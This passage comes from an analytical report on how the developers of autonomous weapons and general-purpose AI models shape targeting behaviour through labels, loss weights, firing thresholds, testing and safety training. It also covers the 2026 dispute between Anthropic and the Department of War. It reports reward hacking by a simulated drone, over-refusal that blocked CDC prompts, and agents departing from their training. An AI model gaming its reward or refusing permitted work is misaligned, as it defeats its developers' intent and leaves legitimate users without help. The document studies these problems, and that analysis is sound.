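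Annotators then label the images, and they often disagree. The rule for settling these disagreements can determine whether the weapon attacks. Suppose that three annotators look at a blurry pickup truck with a long object on its back. Two label it "armed vehicle" and one labels it "civilian truck". Under a majority vote, the truck is recorded as armed, and the disagreement is not recorded. If the same split recurs over hundreds of similar images, the model learns to give such trucks scores close to 1. If the developers use the average of the three labels instead, the scores settle at about 0.67, and a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 does not attack. The developers could also ask an experienced imagery analyst to decide each disputed case, or discard the disputed images, in which case nobody knows how the model will score such trucks.

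Testers also use labels to score the model, so a mistake that all the annotators share will not appear in the measured error rate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026), a comparison of drone detectors for thermal images, found recording and annotation artifacts that hurt performance even on test images from the same dataset as the training images.

People also decide which objects to leave unlabeled. Liezenga and colleagues gave some of their models further training on VisDrone, a collection of drone images from Chinese cities, and left out its labels for two- and three-wheeled vehicles. A detector learns to treat unlabeled objects as background, so a weapon with this training would ignore a motorcycle beside a tank.

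### What the training software optimizes

Training minimizes an average penalty that, by default, weights a missed tank and a false alarm equally. When targets are rare in the training data, developers often give missed targets more weight.

The weights change what the score means. Suppose that the developers multiply the penalty for missed tanks by 10 and use the logarithmic penalty, a standard choice. If p is the probability that an object is a tank, a well-trained model no longer outputs p but

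s = 10p / (10p + 1 − p).

An object with a 47 percent chance of being a tank now gets a score of 0.9. An officer who reads this as "90 percent certain" will greatly overestimate the chance that it is a tank, even though the software is working as its developers built it. The developers can correct the scores afterward with a routine step called calibration, but someone has to remember to do it.

A misspecified objective is one that the software can satisfy without doing what the developers wanted. Suppose they train a simulated drone by giving it a point for every hit on a tank. If repeat hits on the same tank also count, returning to a burning wreck earns as many points as finding a new target, and is easier. Taking points away for hits on civilian vehicles helps only if the simulation includes civilian vehicles in realistic numbers and places.

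If the labels on a targeting model's training images come from a record of vehicles that analysts approved for attack in an earlier war, the model learns to predict approval, including approvals that were mistakes. Its developers may believe it detects lawful targets. A commander in a later attack can change the search area and the time limit, but not what the model was trained to predict.

### The firing threshold

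Suppose that a weapon has found an object that is a valid target with probability p. A wrongful strike costs F, and a missed target costs M. If the weapon attacks, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Attacking is worthwhile only when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target (F = 99 and M = 1), the weapon should attack only if p is above 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so the units do not matter.

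The formula also shows what a given threshold implies. If a weapon attacks above a probability τ, a wrongful strike is being counted as τ/(1 − τ) times as bad as a missed target. The ratio is 9 at a threshold of 0.9, 99 at 0.99, and 999 at 0.999. An engineer who settles on 0.9 because it gave the best overall result on the test images has still treated striking a civilian as nine times as bad as missing a tank, perhaps without noticing. Whoever chooses F and M, or the threshold directly, is therefore making a judgment about the use of force.

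A fixed threshold applies that judgment to every attack, although the consequences of an error vary widely. Missing a supply truck on a quiet day matters less than missing a launcher that is about to fire on a city. A wrongful strike may destroy an empty van or a full bus. The formula also leaves out harm to people near a correctly identified target.

In the Directive's glossary, the Department of Defense explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The department does not use the formula, but this rules out M = 0, which gives a threshold of 1 and a weapon that never fires. The department does not say what level is acceptable.

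Under the Directive, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. When a weapon needs senior review, the reviewers must verify before formal development that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, "consistent with commander and operator intent". The Directive gives the weapon's target selection and engagement logic as an example of what to examine, and a firing threshold is part of that logic. But at this stage no commander has planned an attack, so the reviewers can consider intent only in general terms.

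### The same threshold in another place

The probability that a flagged object is a valid target depends on the local mix of vehicles, as in the earlier comparison of a port and a desert, so the mix also affects where the threshold should be. The table shows what a classifier flags, on average, near a front line and in a district far behind it if it detects 95 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles.

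| Area | Tanks | Other vehicles | Tanks flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 40 | 60 | 38 | 0.6 | 98% |
| Rear district | 2 | 998 | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |

In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the proportion of tanks among all vehicles, the share in the last column is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Developers can measure d and f in advance, but not π.

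The effect on a single image is just as large. Suppose the developers have calibrated the scores for the front line, so that vehicles with a score of 0.99 are tanks 99 times out of 100. In the rear district, the ratio of tanks to other vehicles is about 330 times lower, so a vehicle with the same image and score has only a 23 percent chance of being a tank. To keep the original judgment that a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon would need a threshold of about 0.99997.

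So the developers' judgment about F and M can still apply in the new place, but their threshold must be corrected for the proportion of tanks there. They can program the correction in advance and add a field where the commander enters the expected proportion. The weapon then relies on both the developers' judgment and the commander's estimate on the day of the attack, and an error in either can cause a wrongful strike. Many designs have no such field and apply the laboratory's threshold everywhere, which amounts to assuming that every area has the same mix of vehicles as the calibration images.

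### Unfamiliar images and decoys

This correction works only if the tanks and trucks themselves look the way they did in the training images. When they don't, d and f change too, and no formula gives the new values. This problem, called distribution shift, remains a challenge despite numerous methods for making models generalize better, according to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026).

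Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of the STORE footage, which the project had kept private, so no public model could have trained on it. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best family, RT-DETR, scored close to 30 percent, even though the models only had to find people and vehicles, not tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Further training on the civilian drone images of VisDrone improved the results for footage from the air but worsened them for footage from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is "still crucial". A serious weapons program would presumably do such training, so the results show how models perform when developers don't collect military images, not how well a purpose-built model could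 perform.

Conditions can also vary within one war. Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO tested a classifier on 289 vehicle images, which they had labeled by hand, from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier had no special training on these images. It was right 81 percent of the time on the first video, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third, and they attributed the low score to video quality. With so few images, the exact figures mean little. The spread matters more, because a single average would have hidden the video on which the classifier was wrong more often than right.

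A difference in cameras may be enough to make a detector perform poorly. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* tested one standard detector on four thermal datasets. On three of them, the detector scored between 0.685 and 0.747 out of 1 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Models trained on grayscale images scored below 0.095 on the fourth, LRDDv3, while models trained on LRDDv3 did considerably better on the other datasets. The cause may be that thermal cameras can show heat in shades of gray or in artificial colors, but the datasets also differ in scenery and camera position, so the study could not isolate the effect.

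The type of model also matters. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors of landmines on the ground in images from drones and ground robots. Every detector lost accuracy on images from unfamiliar conditions, but some lost far more than others, and the type of detector seemed to matter more than its size. RT-DETR, which did best on the STORE footage, was mostly among those that lost more accuracy, so developers cannot simply pick the detector that did best in someone else's comparison.

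Some of the evidence is encouraging. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a classifier of civilian vehicles that gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. On 311 images from another source, it kept most of its accuracy for three of the four common types of vehicle. It did worse on minivans, mainly because it gave no answer for 25 percent of them, up from 2.4 percent. The developers' judgment carried over to the new images because the model's confidence fell when the images became harder. A weapon that behaved this way would hold fire more often in an unfamiliar place, which is what a cautious developer would want.

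Developers can also prepare a model for a particular place. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generative AI to make labeled artificial aerial images imitating a new area. Detectors trained on these images had an average precision 4 to 23 percent higher than detectors trained only on images from the original area. But developers can only do this if they know which place to imitate, and planners do not always predict correctly where a war will start.

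An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The Directive's glossary lists decoys, spoofing and jamming among the causes of failure, and the military services must design AI in weapons to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". If the enemy near the front line sets up 20 inflatable tanks that the classifier flags as readily as real ones, the classifier will flag 19 of them on average, and the share of flagged objects that are real tanks will drop from 98 to 66 percent. A higher threshold won't help much, because a good decoy gets a high score. Hitting a decoy wastes a munition, and may also kill people if the enemy has parked it beside an apartment block. The enemy can also choose its decoys after the developers have frozen the model, and can try several designs to see which ones draw fire.

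### Rules on data, bias and records

The Directive regulates these decisions mainly through the department's ethical principles for AI. The "Traceable" principle requires auditable methods, design procedures and documentation, as well as data sources, so that relevant personnel understand how developers made the AI and how it operates. An auditor who could read the labeling instructions, the rule for settling disagreements and the reasons for the threshold would understand most of what the developers decided.

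However, the Directive does not list any of these documents. It instructs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles. The glossary doesn't define "relevant personnel" either. Under the requirement, testers could therefore get full access to the data while the commander who sends the weapon out sees none of it.

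The principle on bias concerns only *unintended* bias, so it does not cover developers who deliberately bias the weapon toward holding fire by setting a high threshold. Unintended bias can come from which images the developers collect. If nearly all the armed pickup trucks in a collection come from one country, the model may learn to treat that country's ordinary pickups as armed, even if annotators label every image correctly.

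Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states "should" prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible". When delegates discussed the clause on 2 September 2026, Ukraine wanted to change "should" to "must", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Ukraine argued that mitigating bias is one of the precautions that parties are obliged to take in attack or defense. Peru suggested replacing "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible". Ukraine's argument would tie the choice of training images much more closely to the law on attacks than the draft did.

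The delegates spent more time on the terms "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The ICRC considered all four essential. It thought the clause containing them, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Such a qualifier is sensible for trained models because nobody can predict one perfectly.

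Britain warned that some delegates might take "traceable" to mean that investigators can trace an attack back to an accountable person. In technical use, the British delegate said, the word generally means that people can reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain thought this so close to explainability that the text would be clearer if it referred to explainability alone. The system's performance, behavior and outputs would then have to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

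Britain described the technical meaning correctly, but dropping the word would have a drawback. An explanation of an output typically deals with one image. Alblas and colleagues describe a common method that produces a heat map of the regions most strongly associated with the model's prediction. The map might show that the model reacted to a truck's shadow, but not that the collection had no aerial images of snow or that annotators settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Finding that out requires the records of how the developers made the model. A rule on explainability could cover those records, but only if its drafters specified them.

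Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, acknowledged that the meaning of the four terms was uncertain and proposed another solution, which was to cover their substance in the rest of the text. Most of it was already there, for instance in the requirement that people can anticipate a weapon's effects. Traceability was the least covered, so Utrecht proposed that states keep records, "such as operational logs", that allow them to review how a weapon functioned. Such a log would record that a drone scored a truck at 0.93 and attacked, but an investigator would also need the training labels to find out why trucks like that score 0.93.

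On 3 September the chair tried to keep the clause by explaining what the terms required in this context, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed under IHL, and the group dropped all four terms before adopting the report the next day.

Türkiye said that states need not share training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is one government's understanding, but it fits the December draft, which encouraged only a voluntary exchange of legal review practices and allowed for national security and commercial secrets. It is also compatible with the Directive's principle of traceability, which concerns the department's own personnel.

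States have good reason to keep training images secret, because an enemy that obtained them could look for gaps and design decoys to exploit those gaps. But secrecy means other governments have to take a state's word for how carefully it made a model. A country that imports the weapon is in a worse position, because its commanders will use a model whose training data they may never see. The importer could ask for access in the purchase contract, and Türkiye's statement would not prevent the supplier from agreeing.

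### The case for deciding early

Developers have time to deliberate. A team can spend a week on one doubtful kind of vehicle, consult imagery analysts and military lawyers, compare ten thresholds on the same images and write down why it chose one. An outside reviewer can read those reasons and object before anyone gets hurt.

Review during development can also reveal patterns that no single operator would notice. A classifier's failures in bad weather, for example, would look to an operator like a few unrelated mistakes. Alblas and colleagues built a tool that helps developers see in which kinds of scene a classifier fails. One model groups test images by their surroundings, and another describes each group in five words. On pictures of dogs, the tool detected image damage, such as motion blur or snow, that the researchers had added to imitate problems in the field. On military images, it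 grouped scenes by surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the results justify fully automatic checks yet.

The other advantage is consistency, since a fixed threshold does not drop when the crew is exhausted or has just lost friends. If a military decides that a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, it can have every drone apply that ratio instead of relying on operators who would each apply their own, which few could state. When the developers find a labeling error, they can correct it and send the new model to every unit.

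Every drone that uses the model makes the same mistake until someone finds the error. If annotators have labeled tracked excavators as tanks, each drone may attack excavators at any construction site it searches. Human errors are often less uniform. If two people check the same target and each independently misses 10 percent of mistakes, together they miss 1 percent. Two copies of one model given the same image miss exactly the same mistakes, so the second copy adds nothing. A different model trained on other data might help, if its developers did not start from the same public images.

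These advantages matter most when the target is military by nature, few civilian objects resemble it and the surroundings are familiar. A ship's defense against incoming missiles on the open sea comes close to meeting these conditions. The legal status of the class "incoming missile" will not suddenly change, little civilian traffic flies like a missile, and a missed target can sink the ship and kill its crew. A drone that searches a town for armed pickup trucks is at the other extreme, because the labels are doubtful, civilian trucks far outnumber the targets and the streets may look nothing like the training images. Another year of careful training would improve the drone's model, but the developers still would not know what was parked in those streets on the day of an attack. Whether the law accepts the developers' judgment in place of the attacker's is a separate question.

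Developers can leave part of the decision about when to fire until the weapon is used, when commanders have information that the developers lacked. They can set a minimum threshold for firing that commanders can raise but not lower, ask commanders for the expected number of targets before each mission, and make the weapon hold fire when its images differ too much from the training set. A commander could then raise the threshold over a crowded port, for example.

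## General-purpose AI models and safeguards trained in by their makers

The developers of a tank classifier know it will go into a weapon, but a company that trains a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, mostly has in mind customers who want help with writing, programming or research. By the time a military starts using such a model, the company has already trained it to answer in certain ways and to refuse certain requests.

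American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. It gets the model through other companies' platforms. Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so an officer may use it without dealing with Anthropic. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses.

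Those are jobs at a headquarters, but a language model that can operate other software can also work as an agent, carrying out a long task without a person directing each step. An agent with access to drone footage and a weapon's controls could choose a target and order the attack. If no operator had to intervene after activation, the combined system would count as an autonomous weapon under the Directive.

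### Feedback, principles and refusals

A company first trains a language model to predict text. The training software runs through a huge collection of books, websites and code and adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at guessing the next word. At this point the model will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. The company then trains it further to behave like an assistant.

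Much of this further training uses human feedback. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually fit the scores to the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

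where P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. An answer that scores 2 points higher should win 88 percent of the time. The software then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. It also applies a penalty if the model strays too far from its earlier behavior, because otherwise the model can drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Raters are slow and don't always agree, so companies also write down principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a principle such as "do not help anyone hurt people", and rewrites it. The developers train on the rewritten answers. A model can also replace the raters in judging which of two answers fits the principles better, so a few pages of text can shape a very large number of comparisons.

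To teach a model when to refuse, developers train it on examples of requests it should decline, such as one for help making a nerve agent, and similar-looking but harmless requests it should answer, such as a question about treating nerve agent poisoning. With too few harmless examples, the model learns to refuse almost anything on the subject. Limits that suit the general public can also obstruct experts. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

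An annotator who labels a vehicle as a tank records a fact that others can check against the image, whereas a rater who prefers one answer to another expresses a judgment about how an assistant should behave. The raters and the people who write the principles work for the company or its suppliers, outside the military chain of command, and may not know that a military will use the model. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the model may describe a blurry shape as a missile launcher with more confidence than the image justifies, even though no officer chose that behavior.

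A general-purpose model's tendency to refuse requests is spread across its parameters, so there is no single setting that an engineer can look up and change, as there is for a drone's firing threshold. Developers measure the strength of this tendency by trying many requests and counting the refusals.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the department

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February, he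 gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February because, he wrote, current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and proper oversight did not yet exist. He added that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability but the department had not accepted. By "fully autonomous" he meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. The Directive's category also includes weapons that an operator supervises, so it's unclear whether his objection would cover a supervised system like Phalanx.

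The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, he traced this complaint to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.

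Amodei denied wanting such a role. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his company's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. Still, a commander who had to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle would depend on the supplier's judgment. The department's worry about this does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

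The evidence that Anthropic could interfere during an operation was weak. The District Court found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The model is static, and updating it means training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was "a purely contractual limit". The government eventually argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version.

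The department's lawyers also told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that its ability to evaluate them is limited, Fortune (2026) reported. That argument is awkward for the department because it applies to every maker's large models, and the Directive requires rigorous testing of any weapon that contains one.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation made under a procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary". She saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

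On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which the majority read as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

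The majority thus treated training as a form of control over what the military can do. That describes the technology correctly, since a company that decides what its next model will refuse partly decides what users can do with it. It is much more doubtful that this power amounts to a supply chain risk, because every maker of such models has it. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law refers to subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

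The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

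### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes much the same limit on weapons, that nobody should use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. But the contract allows the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes", and prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the Directive, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions before deployment.

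The Directive does not generally require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon could select its own targets and still comply with both the Directive and the contract's clause on human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extract, however, the date is attached to the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date.

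OpenAI relies more on technical measures. It runs the models only in the cloud, has engineers with security clearances working with the department, and keeps control of its "safety stack", the software that checks how people use the models. It says it will not supply models without safety training or install models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on such devices.

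That is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, since a model on a distant server could send the weapon its targets. If the model only recommends targets to an officer, the Directive's rules on autonomous weapons may not apply.

The arrangement also gives OpenAI more direct technical control than Anthropic had, although Anthropic was the company the department excluded. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the department is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not alter Claude Gov once it was installed. This comparison fits the view of the D.C. Circuit's majority, which called the core of the dispute "contractual" in an extract published by Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department wanted a supplier to accept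 its authority over lawful uses, and OpenAI did.

### Who can change which limit

The public argument often ran these limits together under the word "safeguards". They work differently, and different people can remove them.

| Where the limit is | Example | Who can change it | Effect on a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behavior | Refusing a request | The maker, by training a new version; for models with downloadable parameters, others can train them further | The model often declines, but not every time |
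| Separate safety software | OpenAI's classifiers; Claude Gov's monitor | Whoever runs the software | Depends on the design; Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see |
| Where the model runs | OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | The company and the department, by agreement | Keeps the model off the weapon's own computer |
| The contract | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Both parties together | Nothing technical; the company can object or end the contract |
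| Government policy | The Directive | The department's leaders | Enforced inside the department |

An "all lawful uses" clause removes the limits a company sets by contract and leaves those in law and policy. The department can change the Directive, the most specific of the remaining limits on autonomous weapons, by itself. This is a reasonable division of authority if military decisions should rest with officials who answer to voters. But the clause also means a company's views about what its model can safely do no longer bind the department, even though the company probably knows the model's weaknesses best. The department can still ask for those views and write them into its own rules.

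Unlike the other safeguards, trained behavior may survive a change in the contract. If a company gives up its contractual restrictions but delivers the same model, the model will still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse. The department therefore can't be sure what it has bought when the contract doesn't cover the model's behavior.

### How well trained behavior holds in agents

The District Court listed among the undisputed facts that models like Claude can give responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, or that reflect mistaken judgments in their training data. The risk is greater when a model works as an agent with little or no human supervision, because it can act on a bad answer. Anthropic therefore does not rely on training alone, and the commercial version of Claude also has software that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.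 The monitor on Claude Gov cannot intervene, and the usage policy is only a written document, so trained behavior is the only one of Anthropic's own safeguards there that can affect what the model does.

Even a low failure rate can make at least one failure likely over many runs. For example, if an agent did something its training was meant to prevent in 1 percent of runs, and runs were independent, a force that used the agent 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one such failure.

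Runs of a model may not be independent, however, because its copies share the same weaknesses, as copies of a tank classifier do. Commanders who plan for one faulty drone in a hundred are not prepared for many to fail in the same situation.

Each new Claude model goes through testing before the department approves it, and this testing could catch some of these failures. According to the court, testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. Testing single responses would reveal less about an agent on a long task, where each action changes the situation for the next.

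None of this gives a failure rate for weapons. Amodei cited no figures when he called current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and his company had its own contract terms to defend. Tests on civilian tasks can show whether safety training holds when a model acts as an agent, but a commander cannot use them to estimate how often an agent would choose an unlawful target, because a military system may have different training, tools and limits. Amodei's doubts are reasonable until tests of the military system itself produce good results. The same uncertainty counts against relying on refusals to prevent misuse, since refusals come from the same kind of training.

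### Refusals and the commander's judgment

Suppose an officer asks a model to help plan an attack on a warehouse, and the model declines because recent images show families sheltering inside. The officer has learned something about this attack and can look at the images again. The decision is still the officer's, and the refusal has informed it. The officer would have learned just as much from a model that gave the warning and then helped plan the attack.

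If the model declines because its maker trained it never to help select targets, the officer learns nothing about the warehouse from the refusal. If there is time, the officer can do the work by hand or use other software, and loses only some convenience. But if the model controls a ship's defenses and an incoming missile is seconds away, a commander who wants to fire cannot, because of a choice made by people who had never heard of the ship.

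Unlike a trained tendency to attack, a refusal cannot start an attack that no commander wanted. Refusing is therefore the safer error in most attacks on the ground, where holding fire usually leaves time to try again, but favoring refusal is a poor general rule for defensive weapons.

The Directive already calls for a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot stay within its limits. A trained refusal can serve the same purpose if the department has chosen the limit and commanders know about it and can plan around it. A limit the maker chose may be just as sensible, and the department can adopt it. But a commander who has not been told about it may first discover it during an attack.

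An officer can see when a model refuses a request, but not how training has shaped the answers it does give. When a model ranks ten possible targets, the officer can't see that raters preferred confident answers during training, or that a written principle has moved a doubtful case down the list. The officer approves the top target and believes the judgment was entirely their own. This hidden influence is harder to reconcile with the Directive's standard than an open refusal, and neither an "all lawful uses" clause nor a ban on autonomous weapons addresses it.

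## Testing, legal review and approval before fielding

Once developers have frozen a model, testers, lawyers and senior officials examine the weapon that contains it, and they can still send the model back for retraining. A commander later relies largely on their findings, because nobody can properly test a neural network just before an attack.

Verification means checking that a weapon matches its specification, and validation means checking that a weapon built to that specification does its job. A detector that meets a required error rate on summer images would pass verification but fail validation if the army needs it in winter. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still changing the design. Military users try the weapon in operational tests, under conditions meant to resemble combat.

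### What the tests have to show

The Department of Defense's Directive requires testing, legal review and approval before fielding for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however it is procured. The tests, together with tactics and personnel training, must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the limits its commander and operator intend, and be robust enough to minimize failures. Testers have to look for unanticipated emergent behavior. For example, ten search drones might each work correctly alone but all dive at the same tank because none takes account of the others.

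The Directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement rather than setting a figure for sufficient confidence. A drone that could hit a crowded street therefore needs more evidence than a jammer that could interrupt a radio link.

The services do most of the testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of them, oversees the standards for operational tests and approves the test plans of major programs and any others under the office's oversight. A cheap drone outside that group is subject to the same requirements under the Directive, but the service that wants the weapon also plans and judges its tests.

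Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that demonstrations of its interface, doctrine and personnel training have shown that people can exercise the judgment the Directive requires. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough. For example, a demonstration could show whether operators who have four seconds to view an image reject trucks that the classifier has mislabeled as tanks. If they approve nearly all of the trucks as targets, better training images for the classifier might help, as might redesigning the weapon to give operators more time.

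### The two senior reviews

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials who approve development judge a design and a set of plans, while those who approve fielding judge a finished weapon and its test results.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
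| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
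| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Four categories of weapon do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment rather than people);
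- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and engage only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for instance by jamming it.

Weapons exempt from senior review still need tests and a legal review, and the department's procurement guidance must require a record of why each weapon is exempt. Phalanx is exempt when a sailor supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against missiles. A drone with a tank classifier needs both senior reviews if the department intends to let it search for its own targets, even if units mostly send it against tanks that operators have picked. An autonomous weapon intended to select people as targets never qualifies for an exemption, because the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets.

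The exemptions roughly match the conditions in which decisions made during development work best, such as a missile attack on a ship at sea. But the Directive does not require those conditions. A supervised gun that protects an air base beside a city can qualify for the same exemption as Phalanx, although the gun's classifier encounters far more civilian objects.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The Directive does not define urgent military need or set an end date for a waiver. Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 waiver clause does not expressly protect the legal review. However, it covers only the requirements for senior review, so the services must still test weapons and review their legality. After a waiver, the test results and legal review should still exist, but the three officials no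 longer have to approve the weapon based on them.

### Models that are older than their first review

Formal development starts late. In major programs, it begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, at the end of the technology maturation phase. By then, a company may have already collected its images, written its labeling instructions, and trained and flown a working model. If the company paid for this work itself or adapted a commercial model, it may have made those choices before the department knew about the weapon.

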